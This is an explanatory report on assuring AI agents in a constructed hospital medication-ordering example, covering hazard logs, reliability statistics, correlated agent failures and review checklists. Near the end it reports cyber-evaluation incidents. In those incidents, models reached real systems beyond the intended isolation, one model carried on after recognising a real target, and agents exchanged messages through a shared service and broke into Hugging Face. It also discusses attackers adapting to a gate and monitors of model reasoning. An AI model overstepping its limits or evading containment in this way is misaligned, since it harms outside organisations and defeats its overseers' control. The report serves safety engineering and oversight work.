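These figures count breaches of the 15-minute rule, but H1 concerns lists that have changed. Assume again that a patient's list changes once every eight hours on average. If the other 980 orders use lists whose ages are spread evenly between zero and 15 minutes, about 15 orders a day will use a list that has changed. The gate lets all of these through by design. If the 20 old lists are each an hour old, only two or three will have changed.

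On these assumptions, the gate reduces the number of orders based on out-of-date lists from about 17.5 a day to about 15. It cuts breaches of C1 a hundredfold but reduces H1 by only about an eighth. The hospital would gain much more from a gate that compares version numbers, or from an agent that always fetches the list just before it submits an order. With a list one minute old, about two orders a day would still be based on a list that had since changed.

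### What 3,000 clean tests prove

To support a lower miss rate, the hospital could submit test orders on old lists and count how many get through. About 3,000 independent demands without a miss would support a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, since 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is about 0.05. This is the same calculation that required 299 clean sessions to support a 99% success rate for an agent. At 20 demands a day, ordinary use would take five months to produce 3,000 demands. If the gate misses one of them, the number required rises to about 4,700.

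The tests must also resemble the demands that the gate will meet in use. Submitting the same 16-minute-old list 3,000 times would test only one case. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds this condition into its estimates for learned components such as image classifiers. It estimates the probability of error on an input drawn from an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. It combines this estimate with evidence of robustness, because a small change to an input can make a learned classifier give a different answer.

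Dong and colleagues also distinguish tests that estimate reliability from tests designed to find as many failures as possible. Zabolotnii's blind set, in which the detectors missed 16 of the 62 faults within their scope, is closer to the second kind. A hospital could use such a set to improve its gate, but could not use the 26% miss rate as g in the calculation.

Even realistic tests can all depend on the same hidden condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues give an extreme example in which one coin toss decides whether all missions succeed or all fail. Each mission has a 50% chance of success, yet half the time the record is perfect, however many missions are run. Similarly, if the hospital runs all 3,000 tests on a day when the clocks are right, it learns nothing about what happens when they are wrong.

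The inference does not hold when demands adapt to the gate. An agent that has an order blocked may try again in another form. If each attempt had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 10% of the time. An attacker who learns from each refusal could do much better. For example, the 3,000 tests may not have included an unusual date format that the gate misreads. An attacker who finds that format can use it for every order, which raises the miss rate to 100%.

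No number of ordinary demands can rule this out, because the attacker chooses the inputs. The hospital needs other evidence, such as an analysis of the code showing that the gate holds every order whose timestamp it cannot read. It should also pay skilled people to try to get around the gate.

The hospital's own staff can undermine the test too, by watching the results and stopping when they look good. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a method that allows for this. Let p₀ be the success rate that the system has to beat, and let y be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The team starts with an imaginary stake of 1, and after each result multiplies it by

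1 + λ(y − p₀),

where λ is the size of the bet. It issues a certificate if the stake reaches 20. As long as the chance of success on the next mission, given all the earlier results, never exceeds p₀, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This holds whenever the team chooses to stop.

If the gate has to beat a success rate of 0.999, betting close to the largest allowed size grows the stake to 20 after about 3,000 demands without a miss, but one miss wipes out almost all of it. Betting half that size takes about 6,000 demands without a miss, but a miss only halves the stake. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked their software on 8,000 simulated runs in which the true success rate was exactly p₀. Across six bet sizes, the software issued a false certificate in at most 4.7% of runs.

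### When two agents share a model

Many developers have one language model check another's work, and often both are copies of the same model. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how strongly such copies tend to fail together. In their main experiment, one agent handed its work to a second in 18,000 retail and finance missions. Fixed code, rather than a model, decided whether each agent had met its contract. The first agent always ran Mistral Small. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from another vendor, for 6,000 missions each.

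| Second agent | Its failure rate | Missions where both failed, out of those where either did | Odds ratio | First agent's failures on which the second succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 | 8.0% |
| Different model, same vendor | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 | 2.8% |
| Different model, different vendor | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 | 12.7% |

The first agent also failed on 39.4% of missions in the same-model condition. If the two copies had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%.

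The odds ratio is the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed, divided by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer this measure because it is less affected by how often each agent fails. By this measure, changing the model clearly weakened the link between the two agents' failures. Contrary to their prediction, changing the vendor as well made no statistically significant further difference. They tried only one replacement of each kind, so they do not conclude that vendors are irrelevant.

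They advise choosing backups that run a different model. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, is a reason for more caution. The smaller model from the same vendor had a much lower odds ratio than a second copy of Mistral Small, so its failures were more independent of the first agent's, but it failed so often that it succeeded on an even smaller share of the first agent's failures. A hospital choosing a second model to review orders should therefore measure how many of the first model's errors each candidate catches, rather than assume that a different model will catch them.

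These agents did successive parts of a task and neither checked the other, so the percentages don't measure how often a reviewer would catch errors. The second agent may also have failed because it received bad work from the first, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because same-model pairs also tended to fail together in two other layouts where the agents never saw each other's output. The replacement models differed in ability as well as identity, and Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the odds ratio after seeing the data. They disclose both problems, and their preregistered measure also showed the strongest link between copies of the same model.

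### Credit without assuming independence

Shared failures can make a system do better than the independent calculation predicts if a task needs both agents to succeed, because more of their failures then fall on the same missions. In the same-model condition, multiplying the two success rates predicts that both succeed on 38% of missions, but they did so on 60%. The same overlap is dangerous when one control is there to catch the other's failures, because it makes the backup less useful than it appears.

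When nobody has measured the overlap, the individual success rates alone still set limits. Suppose a task has four stages, each of which succeeds on 75% of missions, and all four must succeed. If they are independent, the task succeeds with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. But each stage could fail on a different quarter of the missions, in which case no mission succeeds. Or all four could fail on the same quarter, in which case 75% succeed. For m stages with success rates p₁ to pₘ, the probability that all succeed lies between

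max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) and the smallest of the pᵢ.

Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on a worst-case bound of zero, which is correct but useless, by measuring how often pairs or groups of three stages succeed together. They put a confidence interval around each measured rate. A program then searches every pattern of joint success and failure that fits those intervals, and the lowest overall success rate it finds is the certificate. It requires no assumption about how the stages depend on each other, but it does require the missions to be independent.

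The certificate was tested on four agents running the same model over 717 missions. All four succeeded on 53% of missions. The certified minimum was 25% using the success rates of individual agents and pairs, and 41% with groups of three added. Because all four agents had run on every mission, counting the missions where all succeeded would have supported a minimum of about 50%. The certificate is therefore most useful when engineers have tested the parts in smaller groups but never all together. It covers only the models, layout and mix of missions in the test, so a model upgrade invalidates it.

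Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence between stages can overstate the chance that all of them succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which the individual and pair rates match the fitted model exactly, but the true chance that all three stages succeed is 33%, while the model gives 39%. A minimum calculated from the model should be at or below the true value about 95% of the time. It was in 72 of 200 simulations with 250 missions, but in only two with 2,000 missions, because more data made the estimate more precise around the wrong value. Their own certificate stayed at or below the true value in every simulation.

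The same reasoning applies to the hospital's two controls. If the gate misses 1% of old-list orders and the pharmacist misses 10%, the share that gets past both could be anything from zero to 1%. In the worst case, the pharmacist misses every order that the gate misses, and 73 a year still get through. Until the hospital has measured how often both miss the same order, it should credit only the gate in the hazard log.

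To earn that credit, the hospital could send the pharmacist test orders that resemble the gate's real misses, with someone ready to withdraw them before a patient receives the drug. Catching 29 in a row would support a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The pharmacist must see the same list a real order would bring up, including any old copy the record system has stamped as new.

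## What should the hazard log record about a contract?

Once the hospital in the constructed medication-order example has decided how much credit C1 deserves, it has to record the decision in its hazard log in enough detail for someone who wasn't involved to check it. The hazard log rules for health care in England are a useful case because they divide the work between the company that makes a system and the organisation that uses it, and C1 depends on both.

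### What the English standards require

Two standards cover clinical risk in health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other organisations that deploy the systems. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. Each organisation also appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered health or care professional who reviews the risks and signs off the system.

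The standards cover some software that is also a medical device. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* gives the example of a drug interaction checker inside an electronic prescribing system. The standards would probably cover the medication agent for the same reason.

If a company sold the hospital both the agent and the gate, it could test whether the gate refuses old lists, but it could not establish that this hospital has closed every other route to the ordering system or that someone answers the alerts at night. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to tell the hospital about any controls it is leaving to the hospital, known as transferred controls. DCB0160 then requires the hospital to assess and implement them. A contract makes this handover easier to write because its assumptions already list much of what the hospital must do. For C1, the company would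 transfer the checks on timestamps and other routes, and the duty to answer alerts.

The manufacturer must also give the hospital its clinical safety case report. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, does not require this. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, manufacturers may keep their ISO 14971 files private and need only disclose the residual risks, for example in the instructions for use. A hospital that received only those instructions might learn that some old lists get through the gate, but not which assumptions the gate depends on.

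ISO 14971 distinguishes between verifying that the manufacturer has implemented a risk control and verifying that the control works. For C1, the first check would confirm that the gate is running on the live server, and the second that it stops orders based on old lists. The standard also requires manufacturers to consider whether a control creates new hazards, as C1 does when it delays an urgent antibiotic.

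NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026) sets further conditions for suppliers under several of its purchasing schemes, including those for general practice and community pharmacy. The log must show each hazard's history, from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring. It must have version control or timestamps, and the evidence must be easy to review. NHS England's clinical safety group examines the log and the safety case report before authorising a release.

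### Two columns that cause confusion

A log can meet these conditions and still leave a reader unsure what a control achieved. NHS England's template has separate columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls". The *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy that trains people to use the standards, points out that neither standard defines an existing control. The guidance describes it as a measure that is currently in place and will remain so. But a new control is also "currently in place" once someone has installed it, so the log could record its effect as a lower initial risk instead of a lower residual risk.

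For the hospital, this could mean crediting the gate twice. If one person entered 73 old-list orders a year as the initial figure instead of 7,300, and a colleague then applied the gate's 1% miss rate, the log would show fewer than one such order a year.

Safehand avoids this by limiting existing controls to measures that belong to the clinical setting and the product's intended use, such as professional training and normal procedures. Everything else is an additional control. The pharmacist's reading of each order would then be an existing control, and the gate would be an additional one, no matter how long ago the hospital installed it. This is one firm's convention, so a hospital that adopts it should say so in the log.

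### A review with no result yet

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives reasons for revising them, including the spread of AI, short software update cycles, and new risks from systems that share data. Eleven focus groups met between January and July 2025, and all identified gaps that included the governance of AI. They wanted the standards to remain mandatory, with stricter requirements for high-risk systems and more flexibility elsewhere.

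NHS England held a public consultation on the standards from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In the questionnaire, NHS England asked whether the required safety documents need revision, whether the guidance should cover AI, and whether the standards should cover accountability for risks that can transfer across systems. The next step is a report on the responses with a proposed approach to the revision.

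The revision could also carry more legal force. Health and care bodies must currently only "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than a duty to comply, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes compliance as legally required and adopters check it before they deploy a product. Parliament has since created a power to impose a duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use it.

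Nobody has settled what evidence about an AI system belongs in the hazard log. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, notes that the standards do not define how to record a model's transparency or its drift over time. Gigiu proposes adding the output of explanation techniques, such as a ranking of the inputs that most influenced a prediction. This could help the hospital investigate why the agent skips a refresh. The hospital would still need to test the gate, because it has to stop the order whatever caused the skipped refresh.

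### A schema for the contract itself

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* offers a more detailed format, though for the contract rather than the hazard log. The format is intended to help teams maintain their agents. An agent's behaviour often changes because of something outside the team that runs it, such as a new model version or a revised policy, and without a written specification the team has nothing to test the changed agent against. The schema has six blocks, which the hospital could fill in for C1 as follows.

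| Block | Contents | Constructed example for C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Name, version, status, owner, engineering lead, scope | C1, version 1.0, approved; owned by the medication safety lead |
| Situation | Trigger, preconditions, exclusions, acceptable outcomes | The agent asks to commit an order; it may go through or go to a clinician |
| Grounding | Required evidence, which source prevails, how fresh it must be | The hospital's medication list, no more than 15 minutes old |
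| Behaviour | What the agent must and must not do, and when to clarify, abstain or escalate | Commit no order on an older list |
| Interactions | What one party must hand to another, and who owns the decision | The alert names the patient, the drug and the list's age; the clinician decides |
| Acceptance criteria | Test thresholds and limits on time or cost | No test order on an old list goes through |

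The schema separates three responses to a request that the agent cannot complete. The agent clarifies when it asks the caller what they meant, for example which of two patients named Smith the order is for. It abstains when it withholds an action because evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, and says so. It escalates when it passes the decision to an accountable person. The system therefore abstains when the gate holds an order and escalates when it alerts the clinician. If the hospital recorded both as "blocked", it could not tell whether it had a data problem or a staffing problem.

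Each rule has an identifier that never changes. A retired rule keeps its identifier, and its replacement gets a new one. Suppose the 15-minute rule is R01 and the hospital replaces it with a comparison of version numbers, R02. Nobody can then mistake an old test of R01 for evidence about R02.

Tests, gate settings and alerts cite the contract, but the contract doesn't cite them, so an engineer can rename a tool without reopening an approved rule. However, this means a reader can't tell from the contract where the system enforces R01 or whether the tests passed. The hazard log is the natural place for those links, since it can cite the contract, the gate and the test results without changing any of them.

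An automatic check confirms that every rule has at least one scenario and one test, but it does not show that the tests are adequate. For safety rules, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* requires each test case to succeed in all of three to five repeated trials. Passing so few trials is not enough on its own to justify a figure for risk reduction.

The schema also has no field for a hazard or for credited risk reduction. It is a proposal rather than a tested standard. One of the paper's two case studies runs real code but no language model, and the other uses constructed numbers.

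### Missing evidence and a verified negative

The case study with real code concerns treating a missing record as zero, a mistake that is also easy to make in a hazard log. A program must find 600 kilowatts of power across two data centres. The second has 400 available, and the record for the first is missing. The ordinary version treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version that follows the contract reports insufficient evidence and names the site with no record. When the first site really has zero capacity, both versions correctly report the shortage.

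A verified negative means that someone looked where the thing would have appeared and did not find it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* therefore gives each lookup one of four statuses: resolved with a value, successful but empty, failed, or stale. If a required item is not resolved, the agent must abstain or escalate and name the item. The contract must settle in advance whether an empty result counts as a verified negative, which depends on how complete the source is.

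C1 has another gap. At 09:19 the agent fetches the list of a patient who arrived an hour ago, and the list is empty. The patient may take no medicines, or nobody may have entered them yet. The list is one minute old, so the gate lets the ibuprofen through. The hospital could close this gap with a second rule that holds any order checked against an empty list unless a clinician has recorded that the patient takes no medicines. C1 also needs to define a refresh as a successful fetch. Otherwise, software that records the time of a failed attempt could make an old list look new.

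The distinction also applies to evidence about the gate. "The gate held no orders in March" could mean that the agent always refreshed its list, or that someone had disconnected the gate. "No orders bypassed the gate" is a verified negative only if staff compared the two systems' logs and the logs were complete. An evidence field should therefore record what somebody checked, when, and what they found, or "not yet verified" if nobody has checked.

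### The fields of a contract record

No standard appears to prescribe a record that links a contract to a hazard in this way. The *Hazard Log Template* from the CAA, Britain's civil aviation regulator, has columns for the hazard, its consequence, existing and further mitigation, the risk before and after, and the action due. It has no column for a mitigation's assumptions or for evidence that the mitigation works. The *UK Core Hazard Log*, for a specification used to exchange health data, refers to evidence and records the status of actions, and its clinical safety officer approves each version. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* requires the log to be open to safety auditors, assessors and regulators. None of the three has separate fields for an assumption, a guarantee and an enforcement point.

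The record below is a synthesis, with the origin of each field marked.

| Field | Origin |
|---|---|
| Hazard and cause addressed | Ordinary hazard logs; the list of causes the contract does not cover is an addition |
| Assumption | Assume-guarantee contracts |
| Guarantee | Assume-guarantee contracts; the rule identifier comes from *Agentic Behavior Engineering* |
| Enforcement point | An addition |
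| Time to detect and act | An addition, borrowed from the way engineers design recovery functions for aircraft |
| Fallback and its own hazards | *Agentic Behavior Engineering* for abstaining and escalating; ISO 14971 for hazards that a control creates |
| Credited reduction | CAA for risk before and after; a separate figure for one contract is an addition |
| Evidence | NHS England and the *UK Core Hazard Log* |
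| Owner | *Agentic Behavior Engineering* |
| Version | *Agentic Behavior Engineering* and NHS England |
| Review triggers | Ministry of Defence for updates when new information arrives; the specific triggers are an addition |

A record this long takes work to maintain, and a log with hundreds of such records would be hard to read. The hospital needs one only for a contract it relies on to reduce a risk to patients, so it doesn't need one for a rule about the agent's tone.

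### The completed entry for C1

All the details and results in this entry are constructed.

| Field | Entry for C1 |
|---|---|
| Hazard and cause addressed | H1: the hospital commits an order on an out-of-date medication list. C1 addresses one cause, an agent that skips the refresh. It does not cover a change within the 15-minute window, a prescription that another clinic never reported, or an empty list. |
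| Assumption | A1: the list's timestamp is correct. A2: no order can reach the ordering system except through the gate. |
| Guarantee | R01: no order goes through unless the agent successfully fetched the list within the previous 15 minutes. |
| Enforcement point | The gate, which alone holds the ordering system's password. It fails closed if a timestamp is missing or unreadable. |
| Time to detect and act | The gate checks each order before committing it, and an approval expires after five seconds. A separate contract gives clinicians five minutes to answer an alert about an urgent order. Staff met this limit in a daytime drill. Night-time: not yet verified. |
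| Fallback and its own hazards | The gate holds the order and alerts a clinician. This can delay an urgent drug (H2) or interrupt a switch between two drugs. The ward's screen must show "held", so that nobody assumes the drug is on its way. |
| Credited reduction | Breaches of R01 fall from 7,300 a year to at most 73. Orders that lead to H1 fall only from about 17.5 a day to about 15, and this estimate depends on how often lists change, which is not yet verified. No credit for the pharmacist until the hospital has measured which orders both controls miss. |
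| Evidence | R01: 299 varied test orders on old lists, none committed. A1: changes to a test patient's record reached the gate within 20 seconds. A2: the ordering system rejected the agent's own password; log comparisons on 28 of the last 30 nights found no bypass, and data for the other two nights is missing. |
| Owner | Medication safety lead for the contract; head of clinical systems for the gate and both assumptions. |
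| Version | C1 version 1.0, gate software 1.0. The test report lists the versions of the agent, the record system and the ordering system. |
| Review triggers | A new version of any of these systems; an order that bypasses the gate; an unanswered alert; harm to a patient from an interaction; a sharp rise in held orders. |

The test result supports the gate's 1% miss rate with 95% confidence, if the test orders resemble real ones. An assessor can also see from the entry that nobody has tested the night shift and that C1 does little about H1 itself. The hospital might not let the agent commit orders at night until it has tested the response to alerts.

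If a company supplied the gate, it would describe R01 and its tests in its DCB0129 log and list A1 and A2 as transferred controls. The hospital's DCB0160 log would hold the local evidence for both assumptions and for the response to alerts. The two logs should use the same rule identifiers so the hospital can tell which of its checks a new version of R01 affects.

### "Guardrails in place"

The hospital could instead have written a much shorter entry:

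| Hazard | Control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong medication order | Guardrails in place | Low |

Suppose the agent commits the ibuprofen order at 09:12, two minutes after the doctor starts the warfarin, and the patient bleeds. With the full entry, an investigator can see that R01 allows an order based on a 12-minute-old list, and that the hospital had recorded a change inside the window as a cause that C1 does not cover. The gate worked as specified, so the remedy is to improve the rule.

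An investigator with only the short entry would have to start with basic questions:

- Was a guardrail meant to prevent this? "Wrong medication order" could refer to an old list, the wrong patient or a misread dose.
- Is the guardrail a program that can stop an order, or a sentence in the agent's prompt?
- What does it need from the record system, and did anyone check that it was getting it?
- What should have happened when it triggered, and whom should it have alerted?
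- Was the risk "low" before the guardrails or because of them?
- Which version did the hospital test, and is it still the one in use?

Without answers, the hospital might spend weeks looking for a fault in a gate that was working, or add another warning to the prompt. The short entry is also too vague for an assessor to disprove before anyone is hurt. An assessor could disprove the full entry's claim about R01 by finding a single committed order whose list was 16 minutes old.

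## What should reviewers check before they accept a contract?

The completed log entry for C1 records the hospital's claims, but reviewers still have to decide whether to believe them. In the constructed medication-order example, they could work through seven questions. They should start with the hazard, because testing the gate is of little use if its rule would not protect patients even when the gate works.

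| Question | Who should answer | Answer for C1 |
|---|---|---|
| If the system keeps the guarantee, does that prevent the hazard? | Pharmacist and safety engineer | Only in part. The 09:12 order complies with R01 and still leads to H1. |
| Can the monitor see what it needs? | Software engineer who knows the record system | It sees the list's age, but not whether the list has changed. |
| Can any action avoid the enforcement point? | Software engineer, then an independent tester | The agent's own password doesn't work. Nobody has tested indirect routes. |
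| Does the control act in time? | Safety engineer for the gate, ward staff for the alert | The gate does. Nobody has timed the night staff. |
| Is the fallback safe? | Doctor and ward staff | Usually, but not for an urgent drug or halfway through a switch between drugs. |
| Are the assumptions true, and who checks them? | Head of clinical systems, with an independent assessor examining the evidence | A1 passed a test with one patient's record. A2 lacks data for two nights. |
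| What does wrongful blocking cost? | Ward staff and pharmacist | Most held orders rest on lists that have not changed. |

Given these answers, a reviewer could accept R01 as a limit on how old medication lists can be, but could not accept C1 as the main control for H1.

No single reviewer can answer all seven questions. A software engineer can show that the gate holds an order when the list is 16 minutes old, but may not know that doctors change many lists during the morning round. A pharmacist knows this, but can't tell whether the software puts a new timestamp on an old copy. The independent assessor checks that a suitable person answered each question and that the evidence supports the answer. For the question about the hazard, it helps to ask the pharmacist to describe how a patient could come to harm while the gate works perfectly.

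### The cost of holding safe orders

In the earlier calculation, the gate held 20 orders a day, and only two or three of them relied on a list that had changed. If clinicians spend three minutes on each alert, they spend an hour a day on alerts, including more than 50 minutes on orders whose lists have not changed.

Clinicians who find most alerts unimportant may start releasing orders without looking, and the fallback then fails for the few patients who need it. This habit may matter more than the time lost to alerts. Reviewers should therefore ask how often an alert leads a clinician to change the order.

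They might also suggest a better fallback. The gate could return the order to the agent, which would fetch the list again, repeat the interaction check and resubmit. The gate would alert a clinician only if this failed or took too long. But R01 only requires a recent fetch, not that the agent use the new list. An agent could ignore the warfarin on the new list and resubmit the same ibuprofen order, and the gate would let it through. The hospital would need to add a rule linking each interaction check to the version of the list it used.

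### Who writes the tests?

The engineer who wrote C1 should test it, but other people should write tests too, because authors tend to test for faults they already had in mind. Zabolotnii's gates did much worse on faults from another source.

An outside tester should start from the hazard and the gate's inputs, without seeing the code or the existing tests. C1's author would probably try lists 14 and 16 minutes old. A tester who knows only that old lists are dangerous might try the night when the clocks go back. If the agent fetches a list at 01:50 before the change and submits an order at 01:55 after it, the list is 65 minutes old. A gate that uses local time would calculate its age as five minutes and let the order through.

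In the opinion piece *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025) calls for suppliers to run tests designed to provoke failures, such as missing a patient's new medicines, and to include the results in the safety case. Khozam, a pharmacist who leads on electronic prescribing at an NHS trust, argues that DCB0129 and DCB0160 assume that software behaves consistently, that tests reveal every risk, and that live use matches the tests. This concern applies to the hospital's agent, which may start submitting different kinds of order after an update, whereas the gate is ordinary software and should behave consistently.

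Sectors differ in how independent the assessor must be. IEC 61508 calls for an independent organisation at the highest integrity level, but an independent person may be enough at the lowest. Under the English health standards, the clinical safety officer who signs off C1 may be a colleague of the people who wrote it. NHS England also examines products in some of its purchasing schemes, which adds an outside check. A hospital that buys or builds an agent outside those schemes could ask another trust's safety officer to review the contract.

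### Test environments that were not isolated

Assumption A2, that no order can avoid the gate, resembles assumptions that failed at two AI companies in 2026. Both were measuring how well their models could attack computer systems. They had switched off many of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities, so safety depended on keeping the models away from real systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside partner provided the test machines, and Anthropic assumed they had no internet access. The machines were in fact connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. The earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic found all three in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs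 after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

A reviewer would have had to test the network itself, because the written description of the set-up was wrong. Anthropic writes that the companies could have checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs live, and read transcripts or network records more thoroughly. Trying to connect to the internet from each test machine would probably have revealed the open route.

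The same false assumption weakened a second safeguard. The models read in their prompt that they had no internet access, so they initially mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One model later recognised that its target was real and stopped, while an older one recognised this and carried on. A reviewer who counted the closed network and the model's own restraint as independent controls would have overestimated the protection, because one mistake undermined both. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from three incidents.

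OpenAI's case would have been harder to catch. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the test machines had no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company had "tested and validated" the environment. But the machines could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service, and in July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

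A simple connection test could have passed here and falsely reassured a reviewer. They would have needed to ask what else each reachable service could reach, and what would contain the agents if that service were compromised. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls.

There were also signs that the isolation had already failed:

- In late May, an internal team observed agents using the service to exchange messages, as well as instances of disallowed internet access.
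- On 27 June, an alert led responders to one of the tests. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI closed the routes it had identified and resumed the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

The leaders handling the July response did not know about the message exchange or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. If staff had recorded the May observations against the assumption "no internet access", whoever approved the restart might have seen that the assumption had failed before. Closing the known routes was not enough to show that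 the assumption now held.

OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but they did not run on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. However, it improved them with this incident in mind, so they may give less warning of a different kind of failure. A new rule applies the fail-closed principle to people as well as software. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

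The hospital's evidence for A2 has the same weakness as a simple connection test. The ordering system rejects the agent's own password, but the agent might still reach it through a pharmacy messaging tool that turns certain messages into orders. Reviewers should list every system the agent can reach and every account that can create an order, then look for routes between them. They should also name one person to check A2, since the supplier and the hospital could each leave it to the other. That person must repeat the check when the systems change. OpenAI's report warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap.

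### Hazard analyses drafted by a language model

A language model may have drafted the hazard analysis from which the contract comes. Such a model can invent a safety standard or write a constraint too vague to test. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* treats a drafting tool as a system with hazards of its own and applies STPA to it. The controllers include the language model, the automatic checks on its output, the gate that exports finished reports and an on-call engineer. This analysis, which the paper calls meta-STPA, produced eight constraints on the tool:

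| Hazard in the drafting tool | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The tool makes a model call without logging it | Log every call |
| Nobody can reproduce the analysis | Record the inputs and settings of every run |
| The model changes between runs without notice | Record the exact model and version at each step |
| Logs keep sensitive material unnecessarily | By default, store only hashes (digital fingerprints) of the text |
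| The tool's governing principles change without notice | Record which principles applied, with a hash |
| The tool miscounts matching findings because their wording differs | Compare findings by meaning |
| The tool sends out an analysis that failed its checks | Block export until the checks have run, and record the results |
| A tampered system description hides or distorts hazards | Treat the description as data, check its origin, and report any instructions hidden in it |

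These constraints help a reviewer establish where an analysis came from, though the fourth makes part of that work harder. A reviewer can use a hash to confirm that a saved prompt is the original, but can't use it to recover a prompt that nobody saved. A hospital may therefore want to keep the full prompt for any analysis that supports a safety claim, and protect it like its other sensitive records.

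Reviewers can learn little about an analysis's quality from its origin. The paper tested the tool's principles on 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes, scoring responses from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The 21 principles about the analysis itself raised the mean score from 1.03 to 1.85. Adding the eight constraints from the table made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because single requests do not test logging or export.

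Some of those 21 principles make useful review criteria. Every safety constraint should have a measurable condition, a way to verify it and a named party responsible for it. Analysts should state their assumptions and any gaps in the analysis, and should not claim that it is complete or complies with a standard. "The gate shall hold any order whose list is more than 15 minutes old", with a test attached, meets these criteria, but "The medication list should be adequately recent" does not. A well-written constraint can still be a weak control. C1, for example, makes only a small difference to H1.

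The tool can also make an analysis look more thorough than it is. For each command a controller can give, the software creates four slots, one for each of STPA's types of unsafe command. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type doesn't apply. When Claude Opus 4.8 analysed the tool itself, it filled all 156 slots and marked none as inapplicable. A reviewer should find that suspicious, because the fourth type doesn't apply to commands that have no duration.

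The model also proposes the list of controllers. If it left out the doctors who change the hospital's medication record, the software would create no slots for them, and the finished table would have no visible gap.

The number of findings is a poor guide too. When five models analysed the same three physical systems, including an infusion pump, their averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system. Another test checked the tool's analyses of itself for wording that matched the eight constraints. A stronger pair of models covered all eight. A weaker pair covered only three, but covered all eight when given a longer description of the same tool. The paper doesn't compare the analyses with those of human experts, so it can't show which were best. One sensible precaution is to ask a pharmacist to list possible harms before reading the draft, then check whether the model missed any.

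### Do the logs support the claim?

Reviewers also need to know whether the system's logs will contain enough to check the hospital's claims about the contract. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests how often simple rules wrongly classify an AI agent's records as sufficient. The benchmark has 64 constructed cases covering eight kinds of record, such as reasoning traces and logs of blocked tool calls. The records are complete in eight cases. In the others, Solozobov removed or damaged something, for example by deleting the policy that applied or making the identities conflict.

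Solozobov asks eight questions about each decision. The gate's log for the 09:20 ibuprofen order answers only some of them:

| Question | What the gate's log contains |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent that submitted the order |
| On whose authority? | Missing: nothing identifies the doctor who requested the drug |
| What action did the agent request, and what happened? | An ibuprofen order, which the gate held |
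| Which policy applied? | Missing: the log does not give the version of R01 |
| What was the decision based on? | A list from 09:00 and a gate time of 09:20 |
| What data or systems did the action involve? | The patient and the drug, but not the contents of the list |
| Which versions were running? | Missing |
| How strong is the proof? | The agent can't edit the log, but an administrator might be able to |

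Records are sufficient only if reviewers can use them to answer every question that the claim requires. Accepting records that fall short of this is an overclaim. Accepting any case with a decision trace led to overclaims in 48 of the 64 cases (75%). Accepting any record in a valid format produced the same overclaim rate, and accepting any case with a ledger entry led to overclaims in 50%. Accepting everything would have led to overclaims in 87.5%.

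Two stricter rules and Solozobov's scorer produced no overclaims, and all three accepted only the eight complete cases. One rule required four kinds of document to be present, and the other applied a validator designed for the kind of record being checked. The scorer judges each of the eight properties separately.

The scorer was much less reliable at identifying what was missing. Only 56% of its 512 judgements about individual properties were correct. Its judgements on who acted were right in 48 of 64 cases, which is no better than answering "sufficient" every time. Its judgements on what the agent did were right in only 16 of 64, so random guessing would probably have done better. A hospital that used the scorer might learn that a log was inadequate but then add the wrong field.

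Solozobov wrote the cases, the labelling rules, the simple rules and the scorer, and chose the simple rules as weak comparisons, so the percentages do not predict how often human reviewers make this mistake. The benchmark is most useful for its method, which starts with a claim and checks each piece of evidence the claim needs.

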